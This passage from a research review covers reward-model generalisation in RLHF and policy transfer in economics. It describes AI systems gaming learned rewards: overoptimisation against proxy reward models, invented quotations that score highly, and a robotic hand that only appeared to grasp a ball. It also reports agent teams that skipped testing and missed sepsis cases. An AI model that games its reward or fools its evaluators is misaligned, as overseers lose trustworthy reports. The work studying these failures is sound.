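### Adapting the reward to a new person

If people want different things, a developer could learn each person's preferences instead of averaging them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats. A language model optimised for the pooled reward will favour directness and so serve the 40% badly. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalised models could flatter or manipulate users and trap them in filter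 bubbles, and proposes keeping some safety limits the same for everyone.

One approach is to describe the user to the reward model. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, built user profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 100 countries about their beliefs, and added style preferences. They then asked six models which of two answers a given user would prefer. With the full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model was right about 75% of the time. With no profile, the same model was right 42% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

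The models of 2025 could therefore apply a preference once someone had pointed it out, but often failed to find it in a long profile. The 99% is partly due to the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the questions that a strong model answered perfectly when it saw just the relevant facts. When a user's values and preferred style favoured different answers, the models tended to choose the one in the preferred style. Without a profile, they leaned towards secular values and long, confident answers.

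Another approach is to infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this without retraining for each person. They prove that a simple one-layer network, which converts a summary of the choices into a reward by a fixed linear rule, can remain wrong about some people even when given unlimited choices. They conclude that choices alone are not enough. However, under their own assumptions, fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to enough varied choices by the new person would recover that person's reward.

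With only a few choices, though, it is hard to tell a moderate preference from an overwhelming one. Someone whose reward for one answer is 2 higher than for the other has a better than even chance of choosing it five times out of five, and someone with an overwhelming preference would almost always do the same. Sun and colleagues add the time each person took to decide, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In their experiments, this made predictions more accurate on both artificial data and real human decisions. For chatbot answers, a developer would also have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

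### Judges without a settled preference

All these methods assume that each judge has a preference to carry over. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not express one. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

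Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently. When annotators rated two requests with the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of requests, so it is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

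The best reply is that reward models already allow for inconsistency. If someone chooses A over B three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry model treats this as a weak preference, with a reward difference of about 1.1. More elaborate versions can give each annotator a separate noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this treatment for people weighing real considerations, but they object that some variation depends on features that should not matter, such as wording or the order of the answers.

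That kind of variation does not carry over. Suppose an annotator always chooses A under one wording and is evenly divided under another. If the data contain both wordings equally often, A wins 75% of the time, but it would win 50% of the time in a target that used only the second wording. Wording is then an effect modifier, and a developer who had recorded it could correct for it by weighting. No such correction would help with the annotator who rated the greeting, because that annotator may have no preference to recover.

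Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators bias the ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But random error could produce part of this gap, because a careless rating of a request that deserves the maximum of 100 can only be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such annotators produces better reward models. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not correct for it by weighting annotators according to those traits.

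Repeating a small share of the questions would show which annotators contradict themselves, but not which ones consistently understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If the judges took it to mean informative but the users want emotional support, a reward model could predict the judges' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong quality.

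## When acting on the objective changes the setting

A reward model that predicts judges' choices well can fail once a developer trains a policy against it, even if the judges and users want the same thing. The judges compared answers from an earlier policy. Training produces a new policy that writes different answers and favours those the reward model scores highly, including any it scores too highly.

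Suppose answers have an average true reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, and the reward model gives these answers a score of 10, although their true reward is 0. It scores all other answers correctly, so it would make about one mistake in a test on 1,000 random comparisons. The developer then uses best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

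| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking an invented quotation | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 |

The learned score rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then falls back to where it started. The model was 99.9% accurate on random answers, which the developer no longer uses.

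### How overoptimisation grows

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked how the large one scored its outputs.

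They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, where π₀ is the initial policy and π the new one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces it. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, which are invented values, reinforcement learning raises the true reward to a peak of 0.74 at d = 7.4, and the reward falls back to its starting level by d = 20. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

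Larger reward models had a smaller β, and adding more comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty to the reward that grows with KL divergence. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

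Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores where length no longer helps. Ordinary noise in the learned reward cannot explain the decline. If the learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would still add half a point of true reward on average, however far optimisation went.

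The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

How much optimisation a dataset can support remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

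σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the others. The best of m normal draws improves only in proportion to √(log m) when m is large. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and training smaller reward models on its choices. A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a policy. Their theory also assumes that a label gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward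 models generalise.

### When low error is enough

Fluri and colleagues state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a reward model for a one-step choice has an average error of 0.01 on its training data. If an action makes up one in 1,000 training cases, the model can overrate it by as much as 10 without exceeding that average. With any average error above zero, the model could rank the worst action first if that action were rare enough in the training data.

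If every action makes up at least a tenth of the cases, an average error of 0.01 means that the errors on any two actions add up to at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The model ranks a worse action above the true best only if its errors on those two actions add up to at least the difference in their rewards, so the action that looks best can be at most 0.1 worse than the true best. Low average error is therefore enough when it is small compared with the frequency of the rarest action. Drivers choosing among a few roads might meet this condition, but almost every possible text has a negligible probability, so a useful guarantee for text has to limit how far the new policy moves from the data.

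### The coverage coefficient

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a guarantee of this kind. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They measure the distance from the data by a coverage coefficient:

C = √E[(D_new/D_train)²].

D_train is the probability of a prompt and answer in the reward model's training data, and D_new is their probability when the new policy is in use. The average is over the training data. C is 1 if nothing has changed and large if the new policy often produces something that was rare in training.

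Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the new policy's answers. Then C = √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or about 5. Tang and colleagues prove that the average error in the new policy's reward is at most C times the root-mean-square error in training. If the training error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.25. A model that misjudges only the rare kind of answer, by 0.5, comes very close to this limit, because its training error is 0.05 and its average error on the new policy's answers is 0.25.

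This result supplies one of three terms in a larger bound. A developer usually estimates how good a policy is from n prompts with m answers each. The estimate is the average learned reward minus β times the log ratio that defines the KL divergence. Since a few answers have extreme log ratios, developers often clip them to lie between −τ and τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the policy's true value by at most

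(1 + 2βτ)[√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nm)] + C√L + βE|ℓ − ℓ_τ|,

where L is the mean squared error in training, ℓ is the log ratio and ℓ_τ is the clipped version.

The sampling error comes from testing a limited number of prompts and answers. With 4 answers per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is at most 0.14 for 1,000 prompts and 0.04 for 10,000. The reward-shift error, C√L, stays at 0.25 however many prompts the developer tests, because the test uses the same faulty reward model. The clipping error also remains, because clipping changes the quantity the developer measures. A low τ reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error, so Tang and colleagues recommend clipping less as the test grows.

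They also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. If a topic's share of the prompts rises from 10% to 40%, the prompt coefficient is 1.4. Separating the two coefficients helps a developer decide whether to collect comparisons on new prompts or new answers.

For preference data, Tang and colleagues recommend reducing the training error with more relevant comparisons and reducing C with comparisons closer to what the current policy produces. They give no rule for how many comparisons to collect. In the example above, raising the rare kind's share of the training data from 1% to 10% would cut C from 5 to 1.7 and, at the same training error, the limit from 0.25 to 0.08. Under their bound, the best way to test a policy is to use many prompts with one answer each if every answer takes the same resources. If reading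 a new prompt takes eight times the resources of generating an answer, four answers per prompt is best.

The bound applies to the measured value of a single policy. Low regret also requires that the reward model does not undervalue a better policy, which may produce answers found in neither the training data nor the current policy's output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret directly. The answers chosen for labelling must cover a path of policies between those that are optimal for the learned reward and for the true reward. Since the true reward is unknown, the method considers a range of plausible rewards and selects answers that keep the worst-case coverage factor low.

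### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. Just as a developer can weight judges to resemble users, they weight comparisons to resemble those the new policy would generate:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons between answers from the initial policy, π₁.
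2. Train the policy against this reward model for a while, which gives a new policy, π₂.
3. For each original comparison, calculate how much more likely π₂ is than π₁ to produce both answers. The ratio is w = [π₂(winner) × π₂(loser)] / [π₁(winner) × π₁(loser)].
4. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, multiplying each one's contribution to the loss by w.
5. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from π₂ instead of π₁, and repeat.

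Reweighting is useful when the reward model is too simple to be right about every answer, because the weights make it more accurate on the answers the current policy is likely to produce. A model that could represent the true reward exactly would not need the weights if it had unlimited data. Reweighting also assumes that people's preferences between any two given answers stay the same, so it corrects only for covariate shift.

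Ackermann and colleagues again used a large reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often it rated the trained model's summaries above reference summaries.

| Language model | Standard training | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
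| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

Only the first row averages several runs. In chatbot tests, the gains were between two and four percentage points.

Large ratios make the retrained reward model unstable, just as extreme weights on judges do. Among 10,000 old comparisons, only about one would involve two answers of the kind whose share rose from 1% to 50%. That comparison would have a weight of 50 × 50 = 2,500, about a quarter of the total, so one careless judgement could distort the whole reward model. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight is ten times as big, it takes 100 times as many comparisons to get the same bound.

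Long texts make this worse because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. To limit the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised each ratio to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so the comparisons had nearly equal weights, and the results are weak evidence that reweighting caused the gains. In a further experiment with single runs, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training, 67.5% when only the starting point of the KL penalty was changed, and 71.7% with the full method.

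### Invariant features or fresh labels

A different approach is to train the reward model not to rely on whatever distinguishes the target from the source. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses labelled comparisons from the source and unlabelled texts from the target. A critic in the network learns to identify whether a text came from the source or the target, using the model's internal representation of it. Training then adjusts the representation to make this harder, while another part of the network learns to predict the source preferences.

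The theorem shows that the error in the target is at most the error in the source plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of texts. It assumes that the same true reward applies in the source and the target, and that texts with similar representations have similar true rewards. Without the second assumption, the model could align good answers in the source with bad ones in the target.

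| Transfer | Source labels only | Invariant features | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to informal text (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset (accuracy) | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The method did as well as target labels when only the language changed. Translation preserves most of what makes an answer good, so ignoring the language is harmless. The method closed little of the gap for essays, perhaps because a good essay needs qualities that a short argument does not have.

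None of these tests used answers from a policy trained against the reward model, and the approach could backfire on such answers. If the new policy has learned to invent quotations, those quotations are one of the differences between its answers and the old ones. A reward model trained to ignore such differences might be unable to penalise the invented quotations.

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers avoid this problem because judges can see the invented quotations. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to the case where a developer divides the optimisation into r equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one:

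R = d(α − β log d + β log r).

With the earlier values of α and β, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to 1.76. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail when r is very large because it predicts unlimited gains. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

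Fresh labels are also only as accurate as the judges who provide them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior. Experiments in which a large reward model defines the truth cannot detect this failure, because its labels are then correct by definition.

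### When many agents act at once

A policy can also change its setting when many people use it. Economists warn that a programme's effect can change once everyone receives it. For example, a training course may help its first graduates find work partly by putting them ahead of other applicants. That advantage disappears if all the applicants take the course.

The taxi firm could have the same problem. In the target city, the main road is worth −12 and the side streets −10, but these values are for one car. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 cars, and every 100 cars on the side streets add a minute to the trip there, while the main road stays the same.

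| How the cars choose | Cars on the side streets | Value of the side streets |
|---|---|---|
| By the values for a single car | 1,000 | −20 |
| By current delays, each for its own passenger | 200 | −12 |
| To minimise the fleet's total cost | 100 | −11 |

The learned rewards for a minute of travel and a hard turn are correct in every row. In the first row, the cars use the wrong dynamics because their own choices have changed the traffic. In the second, they use the right dynamics, but their objective, which was right for one car, omits the delay that cars in a fleet cause each other. As a result, the side streets end up no better than the main road.

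Copies of one model are especially prone to crowding because they tend to react to the same information in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, a 2026 study of route choice, gave people and language-model agents the same advance warning. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, while none of the agents did.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar effect with nine jobs and two resources, one that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. In each of 24 trials, all the agents chose the larger resource after learning that it had worked, so they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. If each of the nine agents had chosen the smaller resource with a probability of 0.22, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Random variation can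 therefore improve the group's result without improving any agent's judgement.

### Same goal, larger team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model and had the same stated goals. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of patients who had sepsis, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

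The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with each of the next two, and 5 points or less with the others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaved alone, or in one kind of team task, therefore poorly predicted how it would behave in another kind of team task.

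Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This association does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

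Mutual reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, which raised the sepsis score by an average of 32 points.

The training and the stated goals were the same in both conditions, so this is a case of the same objective in a changed environment. But the result doesn't show what the model had learned to aim for. An agent working alone does the same thing whether it aims to make the whole system safe or to complete its assigned task well, because its task is the whole system. In a team, the two aims lead to different behavior, as seeking the coin and running right did in CoinRun. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be a sensible way to follow instructions. The safety lead's success fits either aim, since the role made the safety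 of the whole system part of one agent's task.

### Different users, different goals

In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied agents that share a resource but work for different people. They compared a single agent serving every user (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could communicate.

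| Shared resource and measure | Coordinator: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Team: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In a fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

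Here the assigned objective changes along with the environment. The coordinator has to weigh everyone's needs, while each team member has to help one person. Some of the loss to the group could therefore come from agents faithfully serving their own users, as in the second row of the taxi fleet table. That cannot explain all of it, because many agents also failed their own users. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

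Some failures came from how the agents communicated. A personal assistant often placed the group's order before reading a message containing another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, which changed what the agent knew but not its goals. With the rule, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of episodes, compared with 46% in reruns without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

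In the queue for software changes, the agents could pursue the group's objective once they were told its priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority, the team achieved about 97% of the best possible value without a leader, more than the coordinator achieved.

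## How well preference models and policy effects have travelled in economics

Economists have long known that a policy can change the behaviour forecasters use to predict its effects. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 to explain why the statistical models then guiding governments had failed. Economists now call it the Lucas critique, and it motivated Cao and colleagues' work on identifying rewards.

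Suppose every past rise in household income was permanent, and households spent the whole of each rise. A forecaster who relies on this pattern predicts that households will spend all of a one-off $1,000 rebate this year. But a household that wants steady spending over its remaining 20 years will spend only about $50 this year. The household's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the kind of income has changed.

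Lucas's remedy was to estimate what a change in economic policy doesn't affect, usually preferences and technology, and to predict the new behaviour from that. Russell later gave much the same reason for learning an agent's reward instead of its policy. Economists have followed Lucas's advice for decades, for example in models of dynamic discrete choice, so they have had many chances to test how well estimated preferences predict behaviour in new settings.

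### Lottery valuations in 44 groups

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with data on 44 groups of people from 14 experimental papers. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. The participants stated certainty equivalents, which are the guaranteed sums they considered as good as a given lottery. Someone who considers a guaranteed $3 as good as a 50% chance of $10 has a certainty equivalent of $3 for that lottery. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

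The study compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning algorithms. In expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. The version here had a single parameter, for how quickly extra money loses its value. Cumulative prospect theory had four parameters. Two described how people value gains and losses, and the other two, δ and γ, allowed people to distort probabilities:

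w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 9% and a 99% chance as about 91%. The flexible algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on answers to similar lotteries. Neither contains any assumption about how people treat risk.

Andrews and colleagues first trained each method on some of a group's answers and tested it on other answers from the same group. Both flexible algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

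They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. The table gives 86% forecast intervals for each method's error in a new group, both in dollars and relative to its error after being refitted to that group.

| Method | Error in dollars | Error relative to refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
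| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are nearly equal, but the upper ends are about twice as high for the flexible algorithms. The random forest was more accurate than prospect theory in about 35% of the transfers. When prospect theory was less accurate, the difference was seldom large, whereas in one transfer the random forest's error was almost 33 times that of prospect theory. Expected utility had the worst average fit within a group but gained the least from refitting.

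When Andrews and colleagues chose the flexible algorithms' settings by their accuracy on held-out answers from the training group, the algorithms transferred worse than with default settings.

### How the forecast intervals work

With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to train on one group and test on another. For each method, Andrews and colleagues calculated all 1,892 errors and took the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the interval, so it contains about 90% of the errors.

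A new group raises the number of possible transfers to 45 × 44 = 1,980. The observed transfers make up 95.6% of these. If the transfer a researcher faces is equally likely to be any of the 1,980, its error has at least a 0.9 × 0.956 = 86% chance of falling inside the interval. In general, the guarantee is

(2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of observed groups, r is the number used for training and τ is the upper percentile, here 0.95. More answers from each group don't strengthen it. With only five groups, it would be 60%, however many people were in each.

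The main assumption is exchangeability, which here means that the new group is like another random draw from the collection that produced the first 44. The groups can differ in any way. But the guarantee covers a randomly chosen transfer, so it doesn't apply to a target that a researcher already knows to be unusual, or to one that continues a trend over time.

Andrews and colleagues also considered targets from a different collection. They assumed that any given sample could be up to Γ times more or less likely to occur as the target than as an observed group. The guarantee then becomes 0.9 × 43/(44 + Γ²), which is 56% if Γ is 5, and the interval has to widen to allow for the worst case. The ranking of the methods is more robust, since prospect theory's worst-case upper limit was no higher than the random forest's for any Γ, at every percentile from the median upwards.

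### Same lotteries, different lotteries

Learning quirks of the training group does not seem to explain why the flexible algorithms transferred poorly. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country data, in which 29 groups had valued the same 28 lotteries and the other had valued 24. Such quirks would have hurt the flexible algorithms in transfers between these groups too, but all the methods had nearly indistinguishable intervals for the error in dollars.

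For the 24 lotteries that all 30 groups had valued, the researchers then pooled the answers from every country into a separate sample for each lottery. A method had to learn from one lottery and predict the value of another. The economic models had an even larger advantage than in the main comparison.

An example adapted from the study shows why. Suppose a group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility, with its parameter set to fit the same answer, also predicts $3 for this lottery, so the two do equally well in a second group that values it at $4. People value a different lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. The tree still predicts $3, even though the smallest possible prize is $10, while expected utility predicts just under $11.

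So the economic models had an advantage mainly when the lotteries changed and the source data failed the positivity condition, and little advantage when only people's valuations changed. In three of the groups, every lottery offered the same two prizes. When both models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times when they were trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups at once reduced the gap.

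An economic model extrapolates well because it takes the relation between the values of different lotteries from theory rather than from the training group. A model with the wrong relation would make equally definite predictions, but prospect theory and expected utility came out of decades of research on choices between lotteries.

Those decades also produced estimates of typical parameter values. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tested how well theories predict using these values without any fitting. Einsiedler measured each theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive prediction that the theory achieves. The test data came from one of the papers that Andrews and colleagues used.

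| Theory | Share of its fitted completeness kept without fitting |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 85% |
| Prospect theory | 66% |
| Disappointment aversion | 3% |

Each share is relative to the same theory's score when fitted, so the table doesn't rank the theories. Prospect theory performed best overall. The equations of all three theories ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter values from earlier studies ruled out most of what the equations allowed. So a preference model's portability depends partly on a well-chosen form, but it also helps to know which parameter values are normal, and that knowledge came from many groups. The published values worked less well for losses than for gains.

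### Borrowed valuations and a withheld experiment

Environmental economists often carry over a single number instead of a model. A government that wants to know how much residents would pay for a cleaner river, but can't afford a survey, may borrow an estimate from another river. Economists call this benefit transfer. They test it at sites that have their own survey by comparing the borrowed figure with the local one. Kaul and colleagues reviewed 1,071 such comparisons in 2013 and found a median error of 39%, with a few errors in the thousands of per cent. Part of each error is noise, because the local figure is itself an estimate.

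How much an error of 39% matters depends on the decision. If residents would really pay $30 each, the borrowed figure might be $18 or $42. Either would justify a project that costs $10 per resident, but the lower one would wrongly rule out a project that costs $25. Kaul and colleagues also found that errors tended to be smaller when researchers carried over a function that adjusts for differences between sites.

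In 2006, Todd and Wolpin published a stricter test of the approach Lucas recommended. A Mexican programme called PROGRESA paid poor families to keep their children in school, and the government introduced it in randomly chosen villages first. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of how parents decide about schooling and further children, without using any data from families after the payments began. They could still estimate how parents respond to money, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and those wages varied. The model's predictions tracked the effects measured in the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to find a payment schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost.

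This success fits the result of Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who showed that past behaviour determines the response to a policy that adds a known amount to one option, as a school payment does. The test was also easier than most transfers in one respect, because the families were much like those the model had learned from, although the policy was new. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gechter and others that applied what was learned from one country's cash-transfer programme to another's. There, too, economic models gave better policy recommendations than flexible algorithms.

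### When the measured effect is all that travels

Most policy research measures the effect of a programme in one place without trying to recover preferences, and readers elsewhere hope for a similar effect. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that effects varied widely between studies of the same kind of programme, based on 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme in developing countries. According to the summary in *Generalisability*, in the median case a study's result correctly predicted whether the effect in a similar study was positive or negative 61% of the time. Vivalt had put the figure at 67% in an earlier talk.

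A coin flip would predict the sign of an effect correctly half the time, so one study is weak evidence of the sign another will find. Several studies together can give a better prediction. Suppose three quarters of a programme's effects are positive and the rest negative. Two randomly chosen studies would then agree on the sign 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, close to Vivalt's figure. A reader who knew all the results and always predicted a positive effect would be right 75% of the time.

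Some of the variation has identifiable causes. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after Vivalt allowed for sample size. In *Generalization in the Tropics*, Peters, Langbein and Roberts (2017) describe a programme in Kenyan schools that worked in a small trial with a charity but not when the national government carried it out on a larger scale. The programme's design was the same, but it was delivered by a ministry with limited capacity and political pressures.

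The places that agree to host a trial may also be unusual. Hunt Allcott showed this in 2015 using 111 randomised trials of an American energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million households. The company Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Predictions based on the first ten trials substantially overstated the savings in the next 101, even when they used detailed household data. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas had joined early, and their customers responded more strongly. The companies had also started with the households that used the most energy.

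Allcott called this site-selection bias. Each of the first ten trials was valid for its own site, but larger trials at those sites would have made the national forecast more precise without correcting its error. Andrews and colleagues use the same case as their example of a target that isn't exchangeable with the observed samples.

### Differences between people and differences between places

To correct a forecast for a new place, a researcher has to know which differences to correct for. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) studied this in *From Local to Global*, using a natural experiment found in census data from around the world. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third. Children's sex is nearly random, so comparing these parents with others shows how having two children of the same sex affects family size and whether mothers work. Angrist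 and Evans had used this method in 1998, and Dehejia and colleagues repeated it more than 100 times, with censuses from different countries and years going back to 1960.

They predicted the effect in each census from the others. Data on individuals, such as a mother's age, reduced the prediction errors, but data on the country and period reduced them more. The same personal characteristic can mean different things in different places. For example, a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may respond differently from a woman of the same age in a rich one.

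This helps to explain why results so often still disagree after researchers adjust for people's traits, as happened with the two trials of the drug against premature birth. If something about a country affects everyone in it, reweighting individuals cannot remove the difference. Sampling more people does not help either, because a million respondents in two countries still provide only two observations of how the effect varies with national income. Dehejia and colleagues could estimate such relations because they had more than 100 settings, all with the same treatment and outcome, which they acknowledge is an idealised situation.

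With that many settings, Dehejia and colleagues can use their estimates of prediction error to calculate when a policymaker should commission a new experiment and when the existing ones are good enough. They also use these estimates to choose the site whose results would most reduce the errors everywhere else.

Published trials often omit the information needed to make such judgements. Peters and colleagues read all 54 randomised policy evaluations from developing countries that appeared in eight leading economics journals between 2009 and 2014. Of these, 96% generalised their results beyond the people studied.

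| What the paper reports or discusses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Whether participants knew they were in a study | 35% |
| What would happen if the programme were larger | 44% |
| How the effect might change in the long run | 46% |
| The population to which the results apply, or limits on generalising | 77% of those that generalised |
| How delivery in the trial differed from normal delivery | 20% |

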